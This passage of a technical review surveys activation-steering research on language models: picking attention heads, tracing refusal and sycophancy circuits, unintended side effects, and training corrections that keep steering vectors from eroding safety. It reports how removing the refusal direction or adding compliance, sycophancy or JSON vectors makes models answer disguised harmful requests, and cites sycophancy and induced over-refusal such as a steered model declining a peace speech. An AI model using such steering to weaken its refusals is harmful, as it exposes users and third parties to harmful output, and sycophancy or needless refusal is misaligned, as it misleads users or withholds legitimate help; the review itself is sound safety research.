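A likely reason is that several heads carry the same information. Switching off any one may then change very little, even though steering one strongly could change the reply. Joad and colleagues' refusal directions show a similar pattern.

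Knockouts did identify the best heads for steering Qwen towards verse with difference in means. They can also serve as a second check on heads chosen another way. *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) ranks heads by probe accuracy, tests the top 24 for sycophancy and the top 48 for hallucination, and keeps only those whose removal reduces the behaviour. This should discard heads that merely contain information about a behaviour, but it could also discard useful heads that have backups.

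### An order that reverses on new data

Sycophancy looks much easier to steer than refusal or verse in the averages. But those results come from the same datasets that supplied the steering vectors. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also took the best ways of choosing heads and tested them on other datasets for each behaviour, drawing 100 prompts at a time and repeating the test three times. The table compares the results for difference in means:

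| Measure of success (per cent) | Refusal | Sycophancy | Verse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all settings, heads chosen by activation patching | 42 | 76 | 36 |
| Best setting with fewer than 10 per cent of heads, by model | 64 to 96 | 100 | 94 to 96 |
| New datasets, approximate range across models | 40 to 80 | 10 to 30 | 20 to 80 |

On the original data, the best settings succeeded almost every time, except for refusal in SOLAR. Sycophancy was the easiest behaviour to steer on the original data but the hardest on new data. The results on new data better indicate how the vectors would perform in use, partly because the researchers had chosen each best setting from many using the original prompts.

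#### Sycophancy

The choice of which heads to steer hardly mattered on the original data. Steering a random 3 per cent of Qwen's heads, or about 48, had a success rate of 100 per cent at the highest strength. In SOLAR, steering the top 1 per cent of heads chosen by attribution patching had the same success rate.

This could mean that sycophancy is spread widely through the model, so almost any group of heads can influence it. But the prompts were unusually uniform. Every pair contained a haiku, the same request and the same change from "love" to "hate". A vector could succeed by representing a negative opinion of a poem, which would help little with other kinds of sycophancy. The low success rate on new data suggests that the vector did represent something this narrow.

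#### Refusal

Inducing refusal was harder than changing the critiques. Among the difference-in-means settings that used fewer than a tenth of the heads, the best used 8 or 9 per cent, and SOLAR still refused only 64 per cent of the time. But of the three behaviours, refusal transferred best to new data.

The design of the pairs may explain why. Each refusal pair changed a different word, so averaging would mostly remove anything specific to one word and leave a more general vector. The sycophancy pairs repeated both the changed words and the subject. The verse pairs repeated the instruction but covered many different questions, and their transfer results ranged from as low as some sycophancy results to as high as the best refusal result. With only three datasets, this explanation is only plausible, but building refusal vectors from pairs that all change the same word could test it.

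#### Verse

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say that verse is localised in a small set of heads and that this makes it hard to steer. Their comparison with random heads supports the first claim. For verse, steering heads chosen by activation patching succeeded about 2.6 times as often as steering random heads, compared with 1.9 times for refusal and 1.3 times for sycophancy.

In Qwen, the choice of heads could make a large difference. Steering a random 5 per cent of heads produced no successful replies at any strength, while steering a random 6 per cent succeeded 98 per cent of the time at the highest strength. The larger group may have included a few important heads that the smaller one lacked.

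But steering a random half of Qwen's heads at moderate strengths also succeeded 98 per cent of the time. Steering towards verse therefore doesn't require knowing which heads are responsible, unless a researcher wants to steer only a few. Verse is hard to steer towards because small groups of heads work only at particular settings. At the highest strength, steering the top 4 per cent of heads, as ranked by activation patching, succeeded 80 per cent of the time, but steering the top 5 per cent succeeded only 22 per cent of the time.

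There is also some direct evidence that very few heads can be enough. In OLMo, ReFT produced successful verse every time by changing 1 per cent of the heads, selected by knockouts. However, ReFT learns a change that produces the desired reply, so it may use those heads in a way the model ordinarily doesn't.

Verse is only one style, and other stylistic traits may be spread differently over the heads.

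### What the three tasks measure

We could use the ranking to compare the behaviours themselves if each task were a good example of its behaviour. The sycophancy task is the least convincing example.

#### Harsher criticism is not the same as candour

When the user says "I hate this haiku" and the model criticises the poem, the model may be deferring to the user. Both sides of the contrast can therefore be sycophantic, because the model may praise the poem for a user who loves it and criticise it for one who hates it. Subtracting one side from the other should mostly cancel the deference and leave the difference between a positive and a negative opinion. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues also say that the user's sentiment drives the result on this task.

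An example shows why a harsher reply needn't be more accurate. The user loves this haiku:

> spring rain -
> as the doctor speaks
> i think of lilacs.

Without steering, Qwen's praise included the claim that the poem follows the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Its lines have two, five and five. The steered reply dropped this claim without correcting it. It said that the doctor disrupts the poem's natural flow, and suggested a revision that makes the link between the rain, the doctor and the lilacs explicit. Many readers would consider the unexplained contrast the best thing about the poem.

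The judge's sycophancy score doesn't distinguish honest critique from automatic fault-finding. Buchan distinguishes causal leverage (being able to change a behaviour) from specificity, and this task measures only leverage. A better version would include good and bad poems, each loved by some users and hated by others. A vector that reduces sycophancy should make the critiques depend more on the poem and less on the user, while one that only makes the model harsher would lower its opinion of every poem. Checking claims about syllable counts, such as the false one here, could be an even simpler test because anyone can count syllables.

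#### Refusal in one direction only

The refusal task has a clearer outcome, but researchers want to both cause and prevent refusals. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues only tried to cause them, by making models refuse requests they would normally fulfil. In one example, a steered model asked for a speech promoting peace calls this a noble goal, then declines because such a speech could be seen as glorifying violence.

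That reply shows strong control over refusal, but it is also clearly over-refusal. The success rate measures how well steering can cause this mistake, so it doesn't show how well the chosen heads could improve a model's decisions about what to refuse. Arditi and colleagues tested both adding and removing their refusal direction, but their results don't guarantee that the same heads matter for both.

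The pairs also confound refusal with harmfulness, because changing a word to make a request harmful also changes whether the model refuses. Zhao and colleagues found that adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can cause refusal, so a high success rate can't show which of them these vectors contain.

### Steering every head at once

Choosing heads takes work, and in several cases it didn't improve control. The table compares the best result for a small group of heads with the best result for all heads, using difference in means and the original data. The strength is in brackets:

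| Model and behaviour | Fewer than 10 per cent of heads (per cent successful) | All heads (per cent successful) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, refusal | 94 (7) | 94 (1) |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 100 (6) | 100 (1 or 2) |
| Qwen, verse | 96 (9) | 100 (2) |
| OLMo, refusal | 96 (10) | 98 (4) |
| OLMo, sycophancy | 100 (8) | 82 (4) |
| OLMo, verse | 94 (10) | 90 (2) |
| SOLAR, refusal | 64 (10) | 90 (4) |

Steering every head worked at least as well as steering a small group in five of the seven cases, and much better for refusal in SOLAR. The small group had a large advantage only for sycophancy in OLMo. Steering all heads also worked on new datasets in some cases. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues accept that finding the relevant heads may not be strictly necessary for effective control.

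The strengths in the table suggest why all heads can work so well. If a head's average activation is $\mu_o$ on the original prompts and $\mu_c$ on the contrasting ones, then adding the difference in means at strength $\alpha$ moves the average to:

$$\mu_o + \alpha(\mu_c - \mu_o)$$

At a strength of 1, this equals $\mu_c$, so each head's average stays within its normal range. At a strength of 9, the average goes past $\mu_c$ by eight times the original gap. For example, if the averages are 2 and 3, a strength of 1 gives 3 and a strength of 9 gives 11. A small group of heads may need a shift this large because the rest of the model still follows the original prompt.

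Effects on general knowledge, measured with MMLU, fit this explanation. Steering with the GCM variants that identified the smallest sets of relevant heads tended to lower scores the most, while steering all heads at a strength of 1 often changed the target behaviour and lowered scores very little. Changing fewer components therefore doesn't necessarily do less damage to the model.

However, steering all heads leaves less room for error in choosing the strength in some models. In Qwen, raising the strength from 1 to 2 cut the success rate for refusal from 94 to 6 per cent. In OLMo, the rate was at least 68 per cent at every strength from 1 to 10. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found that steering all heads harmed fluency and relevance in some cases but not others, so a developer would have to check each model and behaviour separately.

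Sankaranarayanan and colleagues expect locating the heads to be more useful for harder goals, such as controlling several behaviours at once. This is reasonable, because vectors for different behaviours might interfere less if they act on different heads. Subbiah and colleagues' style vectors lost much of their effect when combined, so they would be a good test. But Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered only one behaviour at a time, and Izawa and colleagues found that the same three heads controlled six different personas. If behaviours share heads, choosing heads carefully won't stop their vectors from interfering.

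This experiment searched only attention heads, so GCM may also have missed important parts of the model. *Belief Without Justification* studies models that abandon a belief when the user states the opposite, which is closer to ordinary sycophancy than a harsh critique is. In ten of eleven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, it traces the behaviour to a single weight matrix in one MLP. Compressing the matrix's dominant directions reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and amplifying them increased it by 18 points on neutral prompts. Whether the two methods lead to the same part of the model could be tested by applying GCM to MLP outputs as well as heads, using prompts about false beliefs instead of haiku.

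## Tracing how refusal and sycophancy vectors act inside one model

A vector that makes a model refuse could act through the same computation as an ordinary refusal or through a different one. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed how a different computation can produce the same result.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first differs between two prompts, but nothing later in the model uses it. The second affects the output but is zero for both prompts. The activations are (1, 0) for the first prompt and (−1, 0) for the second, so this part of the model doesn't affect which answer each prompt gets. If we move the second prompt's activation along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) until its projection rises from −0.71 to 0.71, the first prompt's value, the activation becomes (0, 1). The second number is now 1, so the output changes through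 a pathway that was dormant for both prompts. Makelov and colleagues found cases like this in the MLPs of real models, though they argue that the residual stream, where researchers add most steering vectors, is less prone to the problem.

In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested steering on two language tasks, putting verbs into the past tense and translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the model's activations when it could and couldn't infer the task from its prompt. The vectors lost almost all their effect when the researchers shortened them to that length. Copying in the natural activation at the same layer and token also had almost no effect. So successful steering hadn't recreated the model's natural activation, at least at the one layer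 tested for each task.

In *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026) investigated the same question for refusal and sycophancy by tracing the connections between components of Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Circuits and how to score them

A circuit is a set of connections inside a model that accounts for a behaviour. In an example from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024), a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". To test a circuit, researchers run the model on the first phrase but give every connection outside the circuit the value it would have on the second. If the model still prefers "are", the circuit can produce the behaviour without the other connections.

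They can also do the reverse and corrupt only the circuit. Let $m$ measure the behaviour, for example as the probability of "are" minus the probability of "is". The two tests give these scores:

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit only}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}, \qquad N = \frac{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{circuit corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

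$F$ (faithfulness) is the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces alone, and $N$ (necessity) is the share that disappears without it. Suppose $m$ is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted one. If $m$ is 4 with only the circuit clean and −3 with only the circuit corrupted, $F$ is 90 per cent and $N$ is 80 per cent. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu call a circuit faithful if $F$ is at least 85 per cent.

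A circuit can have a high $N$ and a low $F$. The behaviour then fails without the circuit but also needs many other connections.

The researchers estimated each connection's effect with Hanna and colleagues' version of attribution patching, which averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean runs. This reduces the error from treating the gradient as constant.

### Before the direction and after it

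Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu divided the model at the layer where they measured each direction and looked for two kinds of circuit. A reconstruction circuit is a set of earlier connections that produce the activation's value along the direction (its projection). A transmission circuit is a set of later connections that carry the effect of steering to the output. Steering skips the earlier layers, so a transmission circuit can explain how a vector works without explaining how the model ordinarily comes to refuse or flatter.

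The refusal vector was the difference between the model's mean activations on harmful and harmless requests at layer 15. There were two sycophancy vectors. One was a direction taken from the end of the prompt at layer 15, and the other was a persona vector averaged over written replies at layer 20. The circuits were found on one set of questions and tested on another.

### Restoring one value for refusal

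To find the reconstruction circuit for refusal, they compared ordinary runs on harmful requests with runs in which they had removed the refusal direction, solely as a diagnostic step. A connected circuit of 699 of the 260,956 connections (0.27 per cent) was enough to rebuild the value along the direction, with an $F$ of 98.8 per cent and an $N$ of 93.9 per cent.

They then tested whether refusal depended on this value. They used a larger set of connections, the 3,000 with the highest scores, whether or not they formed complete paths. Corrupting this set lowered the average log-odds of a refusal from 4.9 to −9.7, equivalent to a fall in probability from about 99 per cent to below 0.01 per cent. Corrupting random sets of connections hardly changed the log-odds. With the 3,000 connections still corrupted, they restored just one number at each prompt token, the layer-15 activation's value along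 the refusal direction. This raised the log-odds to 4.1, recovering 94 per cent of the loss.

This is strong evidence that later layers use the value in determining whether the model refuses. But the corrupted activations came from runs without the refusal direction, so much of the damage probably lay along that direction. The result therefore doesn't show that this value is the only relevant difference between harmful and harmless requests. The researchers also tested restoration only at the start of the reply, not on complete answers.

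Dividing the model at layer 15 also gave a smaller circuit for refusal. A two-stage circuit with 10,699 connections had an $F$ of 85.6 per cent, compared with 71.1 per cent for the same number of connections chosen by tracing from prompt to output in one step. A connected one-step circuit needed 21,605 connections to match the two-stage circuit. However, the first stage passed its whole activation to the second, so this comparison doesn't show that the value along the refusal direction alone was enough.

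### Sycophancy is spread more widely

Sycophancy had no comparably small reconstruction circuit. Here, the corrupted run replaced the value along the direction with the value it had when the model was instructed not to be sycophantic. For the prompt direction, a connected circuit needed 16,451 connections to pass the 85 per cent threshold. For the persona vector, the largest circuit tested had 14,656 connections and reached only 77 per cent.

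The researchers also traced the difference between sycophantic and non-sycophantic instructions without using a vector. A circuit of 9,776 connections had an $N$ of 101 per cent but an $F$ of only 17 per cent. With only this circuit intact, the model's sycophancy score fell from 82 to 27 out of 100, so the circuit was far from sufficient to produce the usual sycophancy. With 99,979 connections, $F$ rose to 77 per cent and the model kept most of its sycophancy, scoring 75 rather than its normal 81.

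To measure how much of natural sycophancy depends on the persona vector's direction, they took a stored sycophantic answer and a stored normal answer to each question. The model's preference is the average log-probability per token of the first minus that of the second. They ran the model under the sycophantic instruction, but replaced parts of its layer-20 activations during the answer with those from the other instruction. The preferences in the middle three rows follow from the published percentages:

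| What the researchers replaced | Preference for the sycophantic answer | Share of the shift removed (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.25 | 0 |
| Value along the persona direction | 0.13 | 30 |
| Everything except that value | 0.06 | 49 |
| Whole activation | −0.07 | 81 |
| The instruction itself | −0.15 | 100 |

Replacing the whole activation doesn't remove the entire shift, probably because later layers can still attend to the sycophantic instruction in the prompt. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, prove that the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as long as the changes are small enough for the model to respond roughly linearly. That nearly holds here, since 30 and 49 add up to 79. The persona direction therefore accounts for a little over a third of the effect that passes through these activations, which is a lot for one direction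 among thousands.

Steering results also suggest that sycophancy can arise in more than one way inside the model. On 300 questions, steering with the prompt direction closed 55 per cent of the gap between the model's behaviour under the two instructions, and the persona vector closed 21 per cent. Using both closed 75 per cent, almost the sum of the two. The vectors acted at different layers and on different tokens, so the results don't show which of these differences made them complementary.

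The 94 per cent for refusal and the 30 per cent for sycophancy are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The refusal figure is how much refusal returns when researchers remove the direction and then restore a value. The sycophancy figure is how much of a natural difference between instructions one value carries. A fair comparison would swap the refusal value between harmful requests and closely matched harmless ones.

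### How steering reaches the output

Steering either behaviour required only a small circuit to carry the steering vector's effect through the model. Steered and unsteered replies soon diverge, so comparing them token by token would mean comparing unrelated text. The researchers instead gave both versions of the model the same partial reply, selected the points where their most likely next tokens differed, and traced the connections responsible.

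The refusal circuit had 8,000 connections, or 4.1 per cent of those available after the steered layer. The circuit for the persona vector had 2,998, or 4.3 per cent. The table shows how the model behaved when steering could act only through certain connections:

| Where steering could act | Harmful requests refused (per cent) | Sycophancy score (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 98.4 | 80.2 |
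| Everywhere | 3.1 | 38.7 |
| Only through the circuit | 9.4 | 39.4 |
| Only through a random circuit | 98.4 | 79.7 |
| Everywhere except the circuit | 98.4 | 80.0 |
| Everywhere except a random circuit | 7.8 | 37.0 |

For both refusal and sycophancy, the circuit carried nearly all of the steering effect, and blocking it stopped steering from working. For sycophancy, this small circuit is clearly only part of the computation that ordinarily produces the behaviour. One likely reason for the difference is that steering adds the same vector every time, while an instruction to be sycophantic changes activations in many ways that vary from question to question.

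### Different vectors, interchangeable circuits

The method of comparing steered and unsteered models on the same text came from *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026), which studied refusal. It used vectors made in three ways: by difference in means, by training a vector to produce chosen replies, and by training one to favour those replies over others. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, a circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the other two when all three steered the same layer. Each circuit contained about a tenth of the available connections, and in Llama a random circuit twice as large did poorly.

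This is better evidence than a count of shared connections, because Hanna and colleagues found that two circuits can overlap heavily even when one of them reproduces the behaviour badly. But the three vectors weren't fully independent. Some of the training replies came from a model steered with the difference in means, which could have pushed the trained vectors towards the same circuit.

#### What attention heads carry

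An attention head's scores determine how much it draws from each position, and its values determine what information it moves. Cheng and colleagues steered three models while freezing either the scores or the values at their unsteered levels. Freezing the scores weakened steering by 9 per cent on average, while freezing the values weakened it by 64 per cent. Removing the vector's direct effect on the MLPs weakened it by 45 per cent, so steering doesn't work through attention alone.

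There is a simple reason why the scores matter so little. Suppose a head gives position $i$ a weight of $a_i$, and its weights add up to 1. If a researcher adds the same vector $s$ to the activation $x_i$ at every position, then, leaving out normalisation, the head's output is:

$$\sum_i a_i (x_i + s) W = \sum_i a_i x_i W + sW$$

$W$ is the weights that turn activations into the head's output. The extra term, $sW$, is the same wherever the head attends, but in a real request the head has to pick up the harmful words from particular positions. Attention scores may therefore matter more for ordinary refusals than for steered ones, but this experiment measured only the effects of steering.

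The extra term can also make a vector easier to interpret. When Cheng and colleagues converted one of Gemma's trained vectors directly into tokens, the closest matches were meaningless fragments. When they first passed the vector through one head's weights, most of the 20 closest tokens were about prohibiting or preventing something.

#### Thinning out a vector

Cheng and colleagues then set entries of the vectors to zero, starting with those that contributed least to steering. They could remove about 85 per cent of the entries in Gemma, 88 per cent in Qwen 3 8B and 96 per cent in Llama while keeping most of the effect. In Gemma, removing entries at random also had little effect on steering until about 40 per cent were gone, so the vectors are highly redundant.

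In Llama, a vector with only nine of its 3,072 entries left could still suppress most refusals of harmful requests. But it no longer induced refusal, and the model still answered 95.5 per cent of harmless requests. Removing more entries also made the steered models somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

How concentrated refusal seems also depends on whether researchers count connections or whole components. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* counts whole attention and MLP components. In four models, 28 to 48 per cent of the components before the steered point were needed to reproduce 88 to 101 per cent of the steering effect.

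### Another contrast, another circuit

The comparison between refusal and sycophancy uses one model, and a single LLM judge, GPT-4.1-mini, scored the written replies for sycophancy. The judge combined excessive agreement, praise and validation into one score, and a narrower definition of sycophancy can give different results.

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) compared prompts in which the user was right about a fact with prompts in which the user was wrong. In each of twelve models, many of the attention heads that responded most to this difference also responded most to the difference between true and false statements. Setting these heads to zero in Gemma 2 2B, where they were 13 of 208, raised sycophancy from 28 to 81 per cent, while accuracy at judging facts stayed at about 70 per cent. The heads seem to help the model resist false claims, so the computation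 that produces flattery could still involve many more components. Many of the same heads were involved when the user expressed an opinion with no correct answer, but their outputs then pointed in a direction nearly perpendicular to the one for factual claims.

Circuits can change even when the behaviour stays the same. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found that a new sample of prompts can produce a different circuit, and that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits. A single circuit can also combine several mechanisms. When *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed two tasks that a model handles differently, standard methods returned one circuit for both. The instruction to be sycophantic may also have mixed behaviours, producing praise in one reply and agreement with a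 false claim in another. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for these, so the circuit of nearly 100,000 connections could be several smaller circuits combined.

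## Side effects on behaviours that were not the target

A steering vector can change behaviours that nobody meant to change. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) measured these side effects across 18 datasets. They steered Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B with five methods, then tested refusal, hallucination, bias, social behaviour, reasoning, honesty, and moral and political judgement.

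The researchers steered models towards three goals: less refusal of harmful requests, less hallucination and less bias. They measured sycophancy only as a side effect. They did not score attempts to induce refusal. Their reasons were that adding a refusal vector makes models refuse everything, and that the unsteered models already answered fewer than 5 per cent of harmful requests. The refusal results therefore show what happens when someone removes a safeguard, and may not apply when a developer strengthens one.

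### Scoring the target and the drift

Let $y_d$ be a model's score on dataset $d$, from 0 to 1, and $y'_d$ its score with steering. Siu and colleagues calculate:

$$\text{Effectiveness} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d \in T}\frac{y'_d - y_d}{1 - y_d}, \qquad \text{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d \in O}(y'_d - y_d)^2}$$

$T$ is the set of target datasets and $O$ is the set of other datasets. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. For example, a rise in accuracy from 60 to 80 per cent is half of the possible improvement, as is a rise from 90 to 95 per cent. For refusal, $y_d$ is the share of harmful requests the model answers, because the goal was to suppress refusal.

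Entanglement measures how much steering changes scores on behaviours that were not the target. It is the root mean square of those changes, so large changes get more weight. Suppose one vector changes four such scores by 5 points each, while another changes one score by 20 points and leaves the other three unchanged. The average change is 5 points in both cases, but the entanglement is 5 for the first vector and $\sqrt{400/4} = 10$ for the second. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as a deterioration of the same size.

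Siu and colleagues compare methods by dividing effectiveness by entanglement. This ratio can favour a method that does very little. One method scored above 7 for reducing bias in two models, although no method closed more than 20 per cent of the gap on bias.

### Which targets moved

Refusal was the easiest target, but only for two of the five methods. These two remove the refusal direction from activations, much as Arditi and colleagues did, and they closed more than half the gap in Llama and Qwen. The other three add a vector, and they never made a model answer more than 7 per cent of the harmful requests used to choose settings.

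A filter explains part of this difference. Siu and colleagues discarded any setting that changed a model's next-token probabilities too much on harmless instructions. Without the filter, two of the addition methods made Llama answer over half the harmful requests.

Hallucination was harder to reduce. Two methods raised Llama's accuracy on factual questions by about half, but from a very low base. A rise from 8 to 12 per cent, for example, is an increase of half but only four percentage points. In Gemma and Qwen, steering barely affected accuracy on these questions. Steering changed bias scores more consistently but only slightly, perhaps because the models already scored well.

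### What drifted

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, combined over the three models and five methods. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as an improvement:

| Behaviour that drifted | When suppressing refusal | When reducing hallucination | When reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
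| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | |
| Refusal | | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Social behaviours drifted most when the researchers suppressed refusal, and nearly all of that drift was harmful. The 12.9-point figure probably understates the problem because it includes methods that hardly affected refusal. The largest deterioration in social behaviour across all the experiments was 76 per cent, which is the worst result from four tests of whether a model is sycophantic, presents itself as human, tries to keep the user talking or favours its developer's products. Sycophancy and attempts to keep the user talking both worsened significantly when refusal was suppressed.

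Some of this drift may be the change in the target behaviour itself, measured by other tests. Joad and colleagues treat it as a kind of refusal when a model declines a question that assumes it is human. If steering suppresses that refusal, the model may answer as though it were human, which counts as a fault on the social tests. Similarly, a model that no longer declines to endorse a user's conspiracy theory will look more sycophantic. Siu and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

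The social scores are also less precise than the others. Each test had about 110 prompts, replies stopped at 64 tokens, and the LLM judge agrees less with people on these behaviours than on refusal. Siu and colleagues advise reading the results as trends. The sycophancy test measures whether the model dishonestly reinforces the user's views, so it can't detect the loss of agreement with true statements that Buchan found.

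Reasoning changed little, but this doesn't show that steering leaves reasoning intact in general. The main tests required only a single answer letter, with no working, and the filter had removed the most disruptive settings. O'Brien and colleagues' refusal feature more than halved accuracy on school maths problems.

Harmful changes made up 60 per cent of all changes but 84 per cent of the squared drift, so they tended to be larger than beneficial ones. The models' political views shifted unpredictably. Reducing hallucination made Gemma agree more often with left-leaning statements and Llama with right-leaning ones, with shifts of up to 28 per cent to the left and 25 per cent to the right.

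### Whether conditional steering helps

Siu and colleagues also compared steering every prompt with conditional steering, which checks each prompt to decide whether to apply the vector. They used no filter in either case. For refusal, conditional steering was as effective as steering every prompt, and its drift stayed close to the level seen with the filter. For hallucination, it was usually the most effective option and added little drift.

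Conditional steering did worse for bias because the bias questions resembled the everyday instructions used to set up the check, so the check triggered too often. Even when conditional steering reduced drift overall, serious side effects could remain. Using it to make Llama contradict supplied texts less often also made the model more willing to answer harmful requests, more biased and worse at moral judgement.

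### Harmless aims that weaken refusal

In the table, steering against hallucination or bias changed refusal by less than one point, but those tests used plain harmful requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, 2026) also tested requests disguised to get past refusal training and found much larger effects.

One study tested CAA vectors for traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness in six models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters. None of the vectors targeted refusal. On plain requests, steering usually changed the share of harmful answers by less than 15 percentage points. On disguised requests, it raised the share by up to 57 points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. Steering towards sycophancy generally raised the share of harmful answers.

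These are extremes; over all traits and strengths, the average change in Qwen 2.5 14B was 3.3 points for plain requests, and 15.6 and 20.6 points for two kinds of disguised request. A model can therefore pass a test that uses only plain requests even when steering has made its refusals much easier to overcome with disguised ones.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, examined two vectors that a developer might use to make a model more helpful. One made the model more willing to comply with requests, and the other made it reply in JSON, a structured data format. The compliance vector raised the rate of harmful answers to plain requests from 2 to 38.5 per cent in Llama 3 8B. This isn't surprising, because the researchers made that vector by reversing a refusal vector.

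The JSON vector provides better evidence of an unintended effect. In Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON replies from 61 to 74 per cent, but it also raised the share of harmful answers to plain requests from 0 to 11.5 per cent.

### Overlap with the refusal direction

Li and colleagues explain the side effect by how closely a vector points along the refusal direction. A vector that points partly against it should weaken refusal, and one that points partly along it should strengthen refusal. They measured each vector's effect as the change in the attack success rate $A$ (the percentage of harmful requests that the model answers) per unit of steering coefficient, then fitted a line to its cosine similarity with the refusal direction $\hat{r}$:

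$$\frac{A(1.5) - A(-1.5)}{3} \approx \gamma_0 + \gamma_1 \cos(v, \hat{r})$$

In Qwen 2.5 32B, $\gamma_1$ was −193, so if one vector's cosine similarity is 0.1 higher than another's, each unit of the coefficient is predicted to lower the success rate by about 19 points more. The correlation was between −0.92 and −0.95 in five models, but there was no clear relationship in the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B.

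These correlations are striking, but judging from the published statistics, they are based on only about nine vectors per model, and they come from the kind of disguised request that showed the clearest effect. Overlap with the refusal direction is a good guide to which vectors will weaken refusal, but most of the effect remains without it. Removing the part of each vector that lay along that direction reduced the average change in harmful answers by only 15 to 25 per cent in the five larger models.

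Li and colleagues suggest this may be because refusal depends on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues found, or because later layers rebuild the part that was removed. Overlap could also be correlated with another property of the vectors that has a larger effect.

Xiong and colleagues offer a different explanation based on the first few words of a reply. A model steered towards JSON tends to open with a bracket instead of "I cannot", and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. Steering changed token probabilities most at the start of the reply, which supports this explanation. They also report that steering moved many harmful requests into the region of harmless ones, but they judged this from a two-dimensional plot of the activations, and such plots can distort distances.

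The two explanations could both be true, since a vector that overlaps with the refusal direction would also change a reply's opening words. Measuring how much the JSON vector overlaps with the refusal direction would help connect them. Asking for JSON in the prompt, without steering, would help separate the effect of the format from the effect of steering.

### Removing the harmful part of a vector

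If the refusal direction accounts for only part of the damage, a better direction to remove might be found by training. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, tried this with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. For each steering vector $v$, they learn a direction $\hat{u}$ of length 1, remove it, and stretch what remains to the original length:

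$$\tilde{v} = v - (\hat{u} \cdot v)\,\hat{u}, \qquad v^* = \frac{\lVert v \rVert}{\lVert \tilde{v} \rVert}\,\tilde{v}$$

Suppose $v$ is (−3, 4) and the learned direction is (1, 0). Removing it leaves (0, 4), and stretching gives (0, 5).

Training looks for the direction whose removal best protects refusal, within two limits:

$$\min_{\hat{u}} L_{\text{safety}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{effect}} \le \varepsilon_e, \quad L_{\text{false}} \le \varepsilon_f$$

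$L_{\text{safety}}$ rises when steering makes typical refusal words less likely at the start of replies to harmful requests. $L_{\text{effect}}$ measures how much the corrected vector's outputs differ from the original vector's on questions about the trait. $L_{\text{false}}$ rises when refusal words become more likely in replies to harmless requests that sound dangerous.

The two limits have adjustable weights. For the steering effect, the weight $\lambda_e$ changes after each step by:

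$$\lambda_e \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda_e + \eta\,(L_{\text{effect}} - \varepsilon_e)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the change. If the limit is 0.003, a current value of 0.005 raises the weight and a value of 0.001 lowers it. The false-refusal limit works the same way. The model's own weights stay fixed, and training takes 90 to 120 minutes per vector on one high-end graphics processor.

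#### How much safety returns

Li and Kasneci tested each vector on plain harmful requests and six kinds of disguised ones, three of which they hadn't used in training. The table gives the average percentage that succeeded at a coefficient of 1:

| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Original vectors | 35.0 | 26.8 | 12.5 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 | 18.8 | 10.8 |
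| Learned direction removed | 15.7 | 7.5 | 2.3 |

Removing the learned direction restored safety almost completely in Llama and took both Qwen models below their unsteered rates. Removing the ordinary refusal direction helped much less.

Li and Kasneci also report that success rates never rose more than 5 points above the unsteered rate, at any strength or for any kind of request, but this holds only for the average over the three traits. In Llama, the corrigibility vector at a coefficient of 1.5 still raised the success rate of one kind of disguised request by 12.5 points, compared with 47.2 points for the original vector.

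The corrected vectors do more than lose a harmful part. These changes for the self-awareness vector in Qwen 7B are averages, in percentage points, calculated from the published results for all seven kinds of request:

| | Vector subtracted | Vector added |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −9.5 | +10.3 |
| Corrected | −14.2 | −10.0 |

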